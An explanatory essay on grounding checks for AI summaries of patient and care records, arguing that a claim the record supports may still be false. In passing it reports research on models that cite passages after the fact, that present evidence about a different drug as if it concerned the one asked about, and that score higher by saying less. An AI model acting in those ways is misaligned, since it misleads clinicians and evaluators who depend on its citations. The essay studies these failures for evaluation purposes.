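# Checking AI answers against care and case records: what "supported by the record" can guarantee

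## What a grounding check tests, and what a care record is

Hospitals, nursing homes and social work departments use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to summarise what staff have written about a person and to answer questions from it. These models can produce fluent sentences that have no basis in the notes, so the people who build or buy the systems test their output. A standard test is the grounding check, or faithfulness check, which tests whether the source text supports each statement in the output. In health and social care, the source text is the source record, which consists of the notes, forms and reports that staff keep about a patient or client.

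Suppose a summary of an emergency department visit contains the claim "the abdomen was examined and was normal". The physician's note has the line "Abdomen: soft, non-tender", and the check returns "supported". Suppose also that the software inserted that line when the physician opened the note, and that the physician, busy treating a broken wrist, never touched the patient's abdomen. The check is correct, since the note does contain the finding, but the note doesn't match the event, meaning what people actually did or said, or what was the case. This example is invented, but researchers who compared emergency department notes with direct observation have found real cases like it.

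### From a question to a score

Many systems that answer questions from records use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages. Software retrieves the documents that match the user's question, and a language model then writes an answer from them. The software usually turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the question and picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. A patient may have hundreds of notes, but only a few dozen passages go to the model.

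Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models still frequently add unsupported information or contradict their sources, even when the sources are relevant. A grounding check looks for these errors using much of the same machinery, but it starts from the answer. Software splits the answer into claims, each a short statement that can stand by itself, and retrieves the passages most likely to bear on each claim. A second language model, the judge, then compares each claim with its passages and labels it supported, not supported, or not addressed by the record.

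The judge's instructions determine what it may consider. Those in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tell it to compare each claim only with a clinician's reference summary, and not to use clinical knowledge to decide whether a claim is plausible. A plausible claim that the summary does not mention counts as not addressed. Certainty is part of the claim, so an AI that turns a possible diagnosis into a definite one has contradicted its source. These rules are sensible for catching a model that guesses, but they also require the judge to ignore good medical reasons to doubt an entry.

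The usual score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, call it precision and write it, in slightly simplified notation, as

Precision = (1/|C|) × Σ [N ⊨ c]

where C is the set of claims in the AI's text, N is the human-written note, and the bracket equals 1 if the note entails claim c and 0 if it does not. Here is the sum for an invented ten-claim summary of an emergency visit by a nursing home resident.

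| Claim in the summary | What the record holds | Verdict | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| She came in after a fall | Triage note: fall at the home | Supported | True |
| She is 81 | Date of birth | Supported | True |
| She takes warfarin, a blood thinner | Medication list from an earlier stay | Supported | False: her doctor stopped it last spring |
| The hip X-ray showed no fracture | Radiology report | Supported | True |
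| The abdomen was examined and was normal | "Abdomen: soft, non-tender" | Supported | False: nobody examined it |
| She reported no chest pain | "Denies chest pain" | Supported | True |
| She had a urinary infection | "Possible urinary infection" | Not supported | False: the culture was negative |
| She received paracetamol | Medication chart | Supported | True |
| A nurse phoned her daughter | Nothing | Not addressed | True |
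| She went back to the home that evening | Discharge time and destination | Supported | True |

Eight of ten claims have support, and the score is 0.8. Seven of the ten are true, but they are not seven of the same eight: two supported claims are false, and one claim without support is true. The relation between the two counts is

share true = (share supported × share of those that are true) + (share unsupported × share of those that are true)

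which here gives 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. The check supplies the 0.8. The 0.75 depends on record reliability, the share of recorded statements of a given kind that are true of events, and nothing in the check estimates it. If half the supported claims were false, the score would still be 0.8 while the share of true claims fell to 0.5.

The score can also change a lot without any change in the documents. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant that chooses which passages to read and reread, defines grounding as the fraction of an answer's claims that the model's own retrieved passages support. Compared with plain retrieval, the assistant raised that fraction from 0.290 to 0.627 with one model and from 0.282 to 0.540 with another. The answers followed the passages more closely, but the passages were no more or less reliable than before. The score also does not measure what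 an answer leaves out, and *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) shows that it rewards a model for saying less.

### Supported and true

Research on automatic summarisation distinguished early on between whether a claim is supported by its source and whether it is true. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had annotators compare one-sentence summaries with the 500 BBC articles they came from. They called a span of words a hallucination if the article did not support it, and a factual hallucination if it was nevertheless correct. Annotators used Wikipedia and Google to identify the factual ones. The best of the four systems wrote faithful summaries for 26.9% of the articles, or 34.7% if unfaithful but true summaries are counted.

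Maynez and colleagues did not test the truth of summaries that were faithful to their articles, and the combined figure counts all of those as successes. A summary that accurately repeated a reporter's error would therefore have passed. The choice was reasonable because the study was about what models invent, and the omission matters little with BBC news. It matters much more when the source is a note that somebody finished at the end of a twelve-hour shift.

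Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, define a statement s as attributable to a source P if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to P, s". They say that they avoid judging whether statements are factual, that they treat the source as a reference, and that anyone who wants to measure factuality must measure source quality separately. In the emergency visit, "According to the physician's note, the abdomen was normal" is true, so the statement "the abdomen was normal" is attributable to the note. The test does not cover whether the patient's abdomen was in fact normal.

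Rashkin and colleagues add that a working system may select its sources for their trustworthiness. A hospital mostly cannot do this the way a search engine can, because the patient has one record, which contains both doubtful and good entries.

Some recent papers clearly distinguish faithfulness to a source from accuracy. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to whatever source the AI cited and lists answer accuracy among the things it does not measure. Under the rubric in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), annotators mark a summary as faithful if it repeats a false claim from the document at full strength, but not if it corrects the claim without saying so. Medical papers often use looser terms. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) uses "factual accuracy" for statements that the source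 health record fully supports. Liu and colleagues say they measure the "truthfulness" of rewritten notes by checking them against the originals. The original is the right standard for a rewriting task, and the word does no harm inside the paper, but it would do harm in a sales brochure. Anyone who reads that a product is 95% factually accurate should find out what the vendor compared it with.

A claim without support in the record may also well be true. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, extracted 33,522 facts from the discharge summaries that physicians wrote for 200 hospital admissions and looked for each in the earlier notes. They found support for 18.8%, compared with 65.4% and 63.5% for summaries by two language models. Dua and colleagues warn against reading these figures as quality scores, because a physician at discharge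 draws on conversations, makes decisions and plans follow-up, and much of this appears in no earlier note. Part of the gap also comes from the data, a research collection called MIMIC-III that lacks many of the notes the physicians would have seen.

### VeriFact, step by step

The most fully documented grounding check for patient records is *VeriFact*, which checks text about a patient against that patient's own electronic record. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues at Stanford released it in January 2025. They tested it on 100 patients from MIMIC-III, which holds records from a Boston hospital with the identifying details removed. For each patient, they checked two versions of the Brief Hospital Course, the part of a discharge summary that describes the stay. The physician wrote one version, and a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the other from the patient's notes.

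VeriFact first cuts the text into statements, either by using whole sentences or by having the language model rewrite the text as "atomic claims", each with one subject and one thing said about it. The two methods together produced 13,290 statements. (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, the current release of the data, give 13,070.) VeriFact cuts the patient's other notes the same way and puts the resulting statements into a searchable database. Chung and colleagues call the statements from the summary "propositions" and call those from the notes "facts" because "they represent known truths about the patient". But no step between the note and the database tests whether the entry was right.

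For each proposition, VeriFact retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the best configurations, with the type of note each came from and, in some set-ups, its date. It drops exact duplicates, which would otherwise fill the list because templated and copied text is so common in these records. The judge, again Llama 3.1 70B, then gives one of three verdicts and a reason. "Supported" requires full support, "not supported" covers contradiction and partial support, and "not addressed" means the record does not mention the matter.

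One of the published score sheets concerns a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. Of the 30 propositions in the model's summary, VeriFact marked 27 as supported, two as not supported and one as not addressed. One of the two unsupported propositions was that the patient was put on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, whereas the nursing notes recorded that staff had intubated him for a procedure. Both events were real, but the record did not show that one caused the other, and a busy reader would probably have missed the error.

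To test VeriFact's verdicts, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling the statements, with three clinicians labelling each one. The majority label became the standard, and further clinicians settled the 478 cases in which all three differed. Chung and colleagues report that VeriFact agreed with this standard up to 92.7% of the time, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. They suggest that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at checking text against a record.

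The comparison sets VeriFact's figure for whole sentences (92.7%) against the clinicians' figure for atomic claims (88.5%). On sentences, clinicians agreed with one another 84.7% of the time, and on atomic claims VeriFact reached 88.8%. VeriFact's lead is therefore 8 percentage points on sentences and only 0.3 on atomic claims. The figures also measure different kinds of agreement. VeriFact's is agreement with a majority label, which removes much of the individual noise, while the clinicians' is agreement between individuals. All these numbers concern summaries that a model wrote from the same notes, where most claims are supported and the verdict is easy. On physicians' own summaries, the clinicians agreed on only 73.3% of atomic claims. Among atomic claims from the model's summaries that at least one clinician had marked "not supported", agreement fell to 34.0%, little better than chance.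 Clinicians can mostly tell when a record supports a claim, but they often disagree about which claims are unsupported.

None of this shows whether the notes were right. Chung and colleagues state that VeriFact treats the patient's record as true and complete. They add that records contain errors from misdiagnosis, miscommunication and pasting outdated text. A clinician may correct such an error in a later note, but the old note stays in the database, where VeriFact can still retrieve it and count it as support. The wrong medication list in the ten-claim example would pass the check in the same way.

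### Failures inside the check and failures behind it

Grounding checks are good at catching claims the model invented, and there is decent evidence for this beyond VeriFact. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), two physicians reviewed 300 claims for which an AI had cited an observation as evidence, and their judgements matched the judge model's 91.3% of the time (a kappa, or agreement corrected for chance, of 0.82). The disagreements clustered where a claim needed one step of medical inference, such as the claim that a patient with a kidney function reading of 72 needs no change of dose, when the source's warning against the drug applies only below 30. By the physicians' count, 29.9% of the claims from a model trained only on final outcomes were fabricated, against 5.2% from the full system. The sample deliberately contained extra fabrications, so the rates themselves mean little, but the judge model's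 verdicts showed nearly the same difference between the two systems. That is good enough for a developer to act on when testing whether a new version makes things up less often.

The check itself can still go wrong. It may split the text badly. *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) found that models vary widely in how they break clinical notes into facts, with Llama-3 producing fewer and less consistent facts than Gemini. Any difference in the number of facts changes the score's denominator. VeriFact once turned a sentence listing several scans and findings into the claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eye, which a heart ultrasound cannot show.

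*Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) describes a subtler case, in which a user asks about one drug and the system presents clinical evidence for a different drug as if it concerned the first. The documents and citations are real and the findings are in the sources, so the answer passes the usual checks. Across 13 models, this happened in 8% to 87% of cases under the most adverse test conditions. In a deployed system tested on 740 drug-disease pairs, the rate was 7.8% overall and 13.6% for recently approved drugs. Caruzzo and colleagues also tested an extra step that checks whether the evidence concerns the drug in the question, and it detected 98.7% of the cases. With a patient's record, a system could make the same error by reporting a sister's breast cancer, listed in the family history, as the patient's own.

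A model can also produce a claim from memory and then cite a passage that supports it. Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations in their experiments were of this kind. A "supported" verdict therefore does not show that the answer came from the record.

All of these are failures of the check itself. The texts contain enough to detect them, or the developer can find them by running further tests on the model, and better splitting, retrieval or judging will reduce them. In the normal abdomen example, the error is in the record. The claim matches the note, but the note doesn't match what happened, so even a perfect judge with the whole record would return the same verdict. More capable models will not help unless they get evidence from somewhere other than that entry. This matters to buyers because a vendor can honestly report steady improvement on the first kind of failure without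 reducing the second.

### The records themselves

How often the second problem arises depends on the kind of record the AI reads. VeriFact and the studies by Dua and colleagues and Liu and colleagues all used clinical notes from the same Boston hospital, but care also produces several other kinds of writing.

Physicians, nurses and therapists write clinical notes, such as admission histories, progress notes, nursing notes, scan reports and discharge summaries. The obvious reader is the next clinician, but billing coders, insurers, lawyers (if something goes wrong) and, increasingly, patients read them too. Much of the text is free prose in heavy shorthand, mixed with wording supplied by software.

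A nursing home assessment is a structured form about a resident's abilities, conditions and needs. In the United States, homes that take money from the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid must complete a standard one, the Minimum Data Set, on admission and at least every three months. Nurses usually fill it in, with help from therapists and social workers, and rely partly on what care assistants have seen or written down. Staff use the form to plan care, and the government uses it to set payments and rate the home. It seems well suited to a grounding check because a claim such as "she needs help to get out of bed" either matches the coded answer or does not, but the code does not show how staff arrived at that answer.

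Care assistants in care homes and home care workers keep daily logs of meals, drinks, washing, toileting, turning in bed, mood and sleep. They often record these as ticks or a few stock words, and often for many people at the end of a shift. Managers, inspectors and the next shift read the logs, and a family may read them closely after a complaint. The person who writes the log is often the only witness to what it records, apart from a resident who may not be able to describe it.

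Social workers write case notes on visits, phone calls, meetings and decisions involving children at risk and adults who need support. Supervisors and workers who take over a case read these notes. Courts may read them too, as may the people they describe in many places. Much of what the notes contain is reported speech. If a note says a neighbour reported hearing shouting, it supports the claim that the neighbour reported shouting, but not the claim that there was shouting. A check that accepts the second claim on the basis of this note treats an allegation as a finding.

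## Find out whom the record was written for

Anyone who uses a type of record as the standard for a grounding check should first find out who its writers expected to read it and what they needed it to show, because both affect which events staff write down and how carefully they do so. For example, a social worker who writes down a neighbour's allegation usually expects a supervisor to read the note, and needs it to show that somebody followed the allegation up.

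### Why records have gaps

Sociologists ran into this problem long before language models existed. Garfinkel (2000), in *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten*, the German edition of a 1967 essay, describes a study of how the psychiatric outpatient clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles, chose which applicants to treat. His team had free access to the files and assumed that closely supervised assistants could extract what was needed. After a trial run, the team decided that the coders needed a degree in sociology, let them draw inferences and encouraged them to search thoroughly, but still got answers to only a few of its questions. For 661 cases, the coders noted whether they could read an item straight from the file, had to infer it, or found nothing.

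| Item | Read from the file | Inferred with confidence | Inferred with doubt | No information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician at the intake interview | 99.7% | – | – | 0.3% |
| Patient's sex | 99.5% | 0.3% | – | 0.2% |
| When contact with the clinic ended | 92.9% | 6.2% | 0.9% | – |
| Occupation | 39.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% | 55.6% |
| Motivation for therapy | 28.4% | 28.3% | 11.3% | 32.0% |
| Planned or improvised intake conference | 9.6% | 34.9% | 10.9% | 44.6% |

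The files nearly always showed which clinician had interviewed the applicant and when contact ended. They were much worse on matters that might explain the clinic's choices. The team dropped some items, including the number of missed appointments and the kind of treatment staff recommended.

The inferred items would cause trouble in a grounding check. In over a third of the cases, trained coders could not read directly from the file whether staff had planned or improvised the intake conference, but they could infer it with confidence. A judge model limited to the text would probably return "not addressed" for many of these cases. A model with looser instructions might make the same inference and return "supported", and the user would not know that the verdict relied on an inference.

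Garfinkel calls such gaps normal and natural, meaning that staff produce them by following the clinic's ordinary rules of good work. One reason for the gaps is that some information is expensive to collect. Staff can get a patient's age and sex almost at a glance, while a full work history takes time and some skill at interviewing. Hiring more record-keepers would solve only part of the problem, because staff also know that much of what they collect is for purposes nobody can yet name, and that some of those purposes could turn out badly for them. When managers insist on paperwork that competes with other duties, staff find informal ways to satisfy the managers while they get on with what they consider their job.

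Forms add another distortion. Suppose a form offers only "yes" or "no", and the clinician knows either answer would mislead. She could write a note in the margin, but she has many such patients and the form has many such boxes, so she ticks the closer answer. Garfinkel points out that she misdescribes the case because she is trying to be helpful and to respect the form. He also found that a small change in clinic procedure could alter what a term on the form meant, even when the printed wording stayed the same. An AI that reads ten years of forms will find the same term throughout and has no obvious way to detect that its meaning changed.

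### An account of events, or proof of proper care

Garfinkel's team could make little sense of the clinic's files as an account of what had happened to each patient, and they wondered why anybody would keep such poor records so diligently. The diligence made more sense once they read the files as material for a possible defence. Staff might later have to show that the clinic and the patient had dealt with each other as they should, and they could use the file to build that case.

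He calls the two readings "actuarial" and "contractual". His example of an actuarial record is a record of instalment payments. Anyone who has learned the rules can read it, and if the balance doesn't match the earlier balance and the payments since, an entry is missing. The contractual reading treats the file as evidence that a service met its obligations, and has little to do with signed agreements. The reader decides which papers matter and what they mean once there is a question to answer. Two similar entries in a payment record are a duplicate, but in a clinic file the second may repeat or confirm the first, and only a reader who knows the case can tell which.

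A grounding check reads every file in the actuarial way, giving each entry a fixed meaning and treating a matter without an entry as "not addressed". Suppose an entry says "Risks of medication discussed with patient". If we read it as an account of what happened, it supports the claim that the patient heard about the risks. But if we read it as proof of proper care, it shows that the clinician knew she had a duty to discuss the risks and stated that she had done so. The entry would be the same whether the discussion lasted twenty minutes or consisted of a leaflet and a nod.

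Garfinkel claims that the need for a defensible file takes priority when an organisation decides what staff must write, so anyone using the file for another purpose has to work with the result. He does not claim that files contain only what should have happened, or that staff usually read them contractually. The table shows gaps in one clinic's files almost sixty years ago. The explanation for those gaps is his interpretation, and he did not test it against a more ordinary one, such as overwork. It does have some independent support from people who asked staff what they wrote and for whom.

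### The notes that staff work from

Ngin (1994), in *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals*, observed nurses in three American university hospitals and then discussed their paperwork with them in groups. The nurses told her that they wrote in the official medical record primarily to meet regulatory and legal requirements. Ngin calls this administrative recordkeeping, and it includes admission assessments, care plans, progress notes and discharge plans. Its main readers are administrators, insurers and regulators, though other clinicians read it occasionally.

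The nurses relied on other documents for their own work. One was the Kardex, a folder with an index card for each patient, which they wrote in pencil and erased as things changed. Another was the worksheet, which each nurse carried through the shift and threw away at the end. They called the Kardex "the bible" and the care plan "just a requirement". A nurse would learn from the card that a patient was hard of hearing, had difficulty swallowing or tended to pull at his drip. Hospitals rarely filed these cards in the medical record. The physician's order was the only working document that always ended up there.

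An AI that reads only the official record therefore reads what the nurses wrote mainly for outsiders. If a summary contains the claim "he has difficulty swallowing", and this was recorded only on the card, the check returns "not addressed", even though every nurse on the ward knew about the problem and it could make him choke.

Ngin also describes how little of a nurse's work reaches the official notes. A frail patient, Mrs Jones, wants to get into bed by herself. The nurse stands behind her while she slowly does so, finds that she has soiled herself, fetches clean linen, washes and changes her, turns up the heating and brings a glass of water. This takes 25 minutes, but the progress notes will probably read "Patient ambulated without assistance". The note is accurate about Mrs Jones's mobility, which is what it is meant to record. A summary that used it as evidence that she needs little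 help would pass the check but mislead whoever plans the staffing.

The expected reader also affects how carefully staff maintain an entry. The nurses kept two similar sets of cards, one for general care and one for medication. They did not always update the general cards on time, but were stricter with the medication cards because a mistake there could lead a colleague to give the wrong drug. Ngin observed the nurses but did not count errors, so this is weak evidence about error rates. It does suggest that, as a rule of thumb, an entry is more trustworthy if a colleague will soon act on it and would discover a mistake.

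Physicians and clinics also keep records outside the official one. For *Ghost Charts and Shadow Records*, Balka studied a neurosurgery unit and a digestive disease clinic in a Canadian hospital in 2007 and 2008. Both kept duplicate patient files, called "ghost charts", which they used to schedule procedures, coordinate appointments and answer patients' phone calls, while the hospital record served as the archive. Some information, such as nurses' notes on what they had taught a patient, was only in the ghost chart. Other sources that Balka reviewed mention staff leaving a chart out on the desk to remind themselves that a test result was due.

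Accreditation bodies rightly disapprove of ghost charts. A physician who sees only one of two files may miss something important, and a patient who asks for the record may receive only part of it. Balka argues that ghost charts persist because they serve purposes the official record does not, and that a computer system will not replace them unless it serves those purposes too. Her study and Ngin's both date from when records were kept on paper, and a modern hospital may well have moved much of this material into its main system. Someone running a check can easily find out by asking a nurse what she looks at first when she comes on shift. If she names a printed handover sheet that is later shredded, the AI had no access to it.

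### Short notes and knowing readers

Even the entries that reach the official record are written for a particular kind of reader. Garfinkel compares them to remarks in a conversation between people who already know what they could be talking about. To read a file without difficulty, he argues, a clinician needs to know something about the patient, the colleagues who wrote the entries, how the clinic runs, what these people have been through together and how staff there read files. Writers leave this out because their readers already know it, so a short note is a bad record only for someone who lacks that knowledge. Heath and Luff (2000), in *Documents and professional practice*, reverse Garfinkel's title and write of "bad" organisational reasons for "good" clinical records.

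A note from a Dutch cancer ward shows how much background knowledge a reader may need. Berg and Bowker (1996), in *The Multiple Bodies of the Medical Record*, reproduce a physician's entry on a man they call Mr Wood. It gives the number of days since he got his own bone marrow cells back and the doses of two antibiotics started the night before, and it ends with "Origin?". A colleague on the ward knows that Mr Wood has a fever and that the physician is wondering where the infection is. An AI that expanded the word into "the origin of his cancer is unknown" would add a claim the physician didn't make, and a judge model given only that entry might not flag it.

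Knowledgeable readers also ask how a piece of information came about. For *Production-Contextual Clinical Information*, Galster sat in on five morning conferences at a hospital heart department in Copenhagen and noted 206 times when further information about a patient came up. In 54 of them (26%), it concerned the circumstances in which somebody had obtained a finding. One doctor doubted a patient's account of his medication because the man had seemed ill at ease. Another would not base a risky procedure on an examination from a different hospital, and a third objected that a heart tracing was more than a week old. The doctors readily changed their plans in response.

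Galster also gave groups of doctors single items from patient records, printed on cards without the rest of the case, and asked what else they would want to know. Of their 67 requests, 40 concerned how the information had come about. This share is not comparable with the one from the conferences, because only the card exercise invited such questions. All the doctors also worked in one department. But a single item on a card is very close to what a judge model receives.

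### How an entry becomes a fact

Berg and Bowker argue that a record helps to bring about the events it describes. The temperature sheet on Mr Wood's ward had lines for every eight hours, so a nurse took his temperature every eight hours. A peak in the curve led a physician to prescribe an antibiotic, and the physician then used the same curve to judge whether the drug was working. The entries affected his sleep, his treatment and what anyone later knew about his illness.

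Their argument is more ambitious than a grounding check needs, but it is useful for sorting claims. For some claims, the entry is all or most of the event. A physician's order for an antibiotic exists because she signed it, and the same goes for a referral or a decision to close a case. For these claims, "supported" means nearly the same as "true". For the claim that a nurse gave the antibiotic, or that the patient improved, the entry reports something that happened outside the record, and whoever wrote it could have been wrong.

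Even a signed order may give a false picture of who decided. Berg and Bowker note that junior doctors often asked nurses what to prescribe while filling in the order form as if they were instructing the nurses. They also describe nurses who might skip measuring the blood pressure of a patient who had been in hospital for several days and enter the previous day's reading. Staff tidy the account in small steps, each an ordinary part of getting through the day, and Berg and Bowker do not think this amounts to lying or a cover-up. The forms add to the tidying because they have spaces for the complaint, the diagnosis and the treatment, in that order, so the finished record reads as though a physician had reasoned from one to the next. Later summaries omit the doubts, the discarded ideas and the patient's fears.

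Berg and Bowker quote the sociologist Dorothy Smith, who wrote that once an account is on paper, most traces of how it was made disappear and there is "only the text which aims at being read as 'what actually happened'". Auditors, insurers and judges then treat that text as authoritative evidence of the original event.

Software can complete this process in a fraction of a second. VeriFact's judge model is given the type of note and sometimes the date, but not whether the nurse measured the blood pressure or repeated yesterday's figure. Even an auditor who takes a document at face value could phone the ward, whereas the judge model has only the text. A designer could supply more provenance and ask the model to weigh it, as the Copenhagen doctors did, but only if somebody had recorded it.

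### Whether to reuse records at all

One response is to use data only for the purpose for which they were collected. Johan van der Lei proposed this rule in 1991 and called it the first law of medical informatics. He thought people easily misinterpret health data outside their original setting (Peek and Rodrigues, 2018, *Three controversies in health data science*).

Peek and Rodrigues collect much evidence that supports him. In one study of primary care physicians, some updated the patient's list of current problems at 5% of visits and others at 60%, so what a missing problem means depends on the physician. In another case, a change in diagnosis codes over time made heart attacks seem to be increasing. The presence of an entry can also mislead. Researchers who include only patients with at least one recorded blood pressure end up with an older and sicker group than they intended, because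 healthy people see the doctor less.

Clinical trials recruit selected patients under controlled conditions and often exclude people with several illnesses, whom physicians are likely to see. The case for reusing routine records starts with the fact that they cover these patients, in very large numbers, over many years and at little extra cost. Peek and Rodrigues give three examples of such research, all of which a ban on reuse would have prevented. Mathews and colleagues linked the records of 10.9 million Australians and found that cancer was 24% more common in those who had had a CT scan, after allowing for age, sex and year of birth. Been and colleagues used records of 10.2 million live births and 52,000 stillbirths in England to estimate that the 2007 smoking ban had prevented 991 stillbirths and 430 deaths of newborns in four years. De Vries and colleagues found in Dutch insurance claims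 that heart patients who received rehabilitation had a 35% lower death rate.

All of these results can be disputed, as Peek and Rodrigues acknowledge. Some of the Australians may have had a scan because of an undiagnosed cancer, although the researchers excluded anyone diagnosed with cancer within a year of the scan. Care of newborns probably improved in the same years as the smoking ban. The Dutch figure is much higher than trials usually find. More data will not fix these problems, because a larger sample reduces chance error but not bias. Peek and Rodrigues take neither side. When they put van der Lei's rule to a vote at a data science conference in 2016, 27% agreed with it and 73% did not.

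The majority was right to reject a ban, which would be even harder to justify in everyday care. Ngin's nurses read the official record when they had been away or had a new patient, whatever they thought of its purpose. An emergency physician would be foolish to ignore a penicillin allergy mentioned in a letter just because the letter was written to arrange a knee operation.

Still, the three successes don't show that any entry can be used for any purpose. They relied largely on entries that leave the writer little room for judgement, such as those recording a scan, a stillbirth or a drug supplied by a pharmacy. Where the data were thinner, the researchers had to think about why an entry existed. The Dutch claims data contained no measure of how well a patient's heart worked, so De Vries and colleagues used substitutes such as prescriptions for digitalis, which physicians typically give to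 people with weak hearts. The three successes also concern populations, in which scattered errors may matter little. A grounding check gives a verdict on a single claim about one person, so if the entry behind it is wrong, there are no other cases to average out the error. Van der Lei's rule is too strict as a ban, but it is a useful warning against using an entry to settle something that its writer had no reason to get right.

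Peek and Rodrigues want records to state who captured each entry, when, how and for what purpose. That would help, but Galster cites an argument by Berg and Goorman that the burden of recording such context easily outweighs the benefit. He adds that the writer cannot know which details a later reader will need. He thinks software can often supply the basic who, what, when and where, but a person will probably need to write down the why and how. For a grounding check, finding out the why and how once for each type of record, instead of for each entry, would take less work.

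### Questions to put to a record type

Six questions cover most of what the check's designer needs to know.

1. Who did the writer expect to read the entry, and what did the writer need it to show?
2. Did the writer see the event, hear about it, infer it or carry it over from an earlier entry?
3. How long after the event did the writer make the entry?
4. Which answers did the form or software allow, and what happens if the writer leaves a blank?
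5. Will anybody act on the entry soon enough to notice a mistake?
6. What do staff need to know that they keep somewhere else?

A manager can answer some of these questions with a blank form and the software's time stamps. For the rest, someone has to talk to the people who fill in the form and preferably watch them through a shift. The answers below are for two invented records, and the answers for another home or council might be quite different.

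The first record is a night log from a nursing home. Care assistants must turn one resident, who cannot move by himself, every two hours to prevent pressure sores. The log has ticks at 22:00, midnight, 02:00, 04:00 and 06:00, but the software shows that one assistant entered all five at 06:40. She expected the manager and perhaps an inspector to read them, and she needed them to show that the night staff had followed the care plan. She did some of the turns herself and assumed that a colleague had done the others. The form allows only a tick or a blank, and the manager asks about blanks. Nobody on the day shift acts on a tick, so a false one would go unnoticed unless the man developed a sore. The assistants tell one another at handover what the day shift does need to know, such as that he cries out when staff roll him onto his left side.

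This log supports the claim that staff recorded five turns, but it is weak evidence that he was on his other side by ten past two. A comment from the same assistant, such as "refused his tea, says hip is sore", would deserve more trust than the ticks, because nothing obliged her to write it, she had probably heard him say it, and she was writing for a colleague who could go and ask him.

The other record is a social worker's assessment of a woman of 84 who lives alone and has asked for help at home. The worker visited for fifty minutes, with the woman's daughter present, and wrote the assessment two days later. She expected a funding panel to use it to judge whether the woman met the criteria for support, so she organized it under those criteria. For meals, the form offers "independent", "needs some help" and "unable", and the worker cannot leave the answer blank. She chose "unable" and added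 that, according to the daughter, her mother had twice left a pan on a lit stove. The woman herself said she managed perfectly well. Home care staff will be in the woman's kitchen within weeks and may find that she cooks better than the form suggests, but they have no routine way to correct the assessment. The worker wrote in her notebook, but not in the assessment, that mother and daughter seemed to be in the middle of a quarrel.

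A checker can safely accept that the worker assessed the woman as unable to prepare meals, and that the daughter reported the two incidents with the pan. The claim that the woman cannot cook needs more evidence, because the worker only saw the kitchen and heard two people disagree about whether she could cook, and nobody asked her to make lunch.

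## Records written to be paid

The social worker in the last example wrote her assessment to fit a funding panel's criteria. For about 25 years, American physicians worked under far more detailed criteria, and their fee for a visit depended partly on how many questions and examination findings the note listed. The quickest way to meet such a rule is to have software insert ready-made wording, called template text, into the note.

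### Fees that depended on counts

Medicare, which covers older and some disabled Americans, pays physicians more for a visit at a higher "level". Under the *1995 Documentation Guidelines for Evaluation & Management Services*, the level of most visits depended on the history the physician took, the physical examination and the complexity of the medical decisions. The record also had to support the codes on the bill. According to the official answers in CPT Assistant's *Documentation Guidelines for Evaluation and Management Services Questions and Answers* (1995), physicians did not have to follow the guidelines, but Medicare's reviewers would use them to help verify that physicians had actually provided the services. These reviewers read notes in the way Garfinkel called contractual, as proof that somebody had done the work.

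The *1997 Documentation Guidelines for Evaluation and Management Services* give exact counts. They divide the body into 14 systems for the "review of systems", in which the physician asks about symptoms in the eyes, lungs, skin and so on, and they list the elements of an examination, such as assessing hearing or inspecting the teeth and gums.

| Type of history or examination | Symptom systems to document | Examination elements (general examination) |
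|---|---|---|
| Problem focused | None | 1 to 5 |
| Expanded problem focused | The one with the problem | At least 6 |
| Detailed | 2 to 9 | At least 2 in each of 6 systems or areas, or 12 in total |
| Comprehensive | At least 10 | At least 2 in each of 9 systems or areas |

A long history could not raise the fee by itself, because the billing level depended on two or three of the components together. But a physician who had made a difficult decision could be paid less if the note listed too few body systems.

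Normal findings took much less writing to record than abnormal ones. A physician who wrote "abnormal" had to describe the abnormality, while "negative" or "normal" was enough for any part of the body without symptoms. In a complete symptom review, the physician wrote out the positive answers and the relevant negative ones, and could cover the rest with a note that all other systems were negative. The guidelines also let physicians reuse an earlier symptom review if they noted its date and any changes, which made copying text more attractive.

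Suppose a hospital's software opens each note with two normal findings for each of nine body systems, and the physician changes whatever is abnormal. The note then meets the documentation count for a comprehensive examination before anyone has examined the patient. The guidelines required physicians to perform the elements as well as document them, and left the extent of the examination to clinical judgement. But a reviewer who had only the note could count only what the physician had documented.

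### The revisions of 2021 and 2023

Medicare has since dropped these counts. CGS Medicare (2024), a contractor that handles Medicare claims, dates the change to 1 January 2021 for office visits and to 1 January 2023 for visits in hospitals, emergency departments, nursing facilities and homes. According to *Evaluation & Management Services*, a guide from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), history and examination no longer affect the billing level. Physicians choose the level for most visits by the complexity of their decisions or the time they spent, and for emergency visits by the complexity of their decisions alone. They should still take a medically appropriate history and examine the patient where needed, but the amount they write should not be the main influence on the bill.

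Payment still depends on the note. CMS estimates that 10.3% of payments for these visits, or $3.9 billion, were improper in the 2024 reporting period. Insufficient documentation accounted for 34.1% of that sum and missing documentation for another 13.1%.

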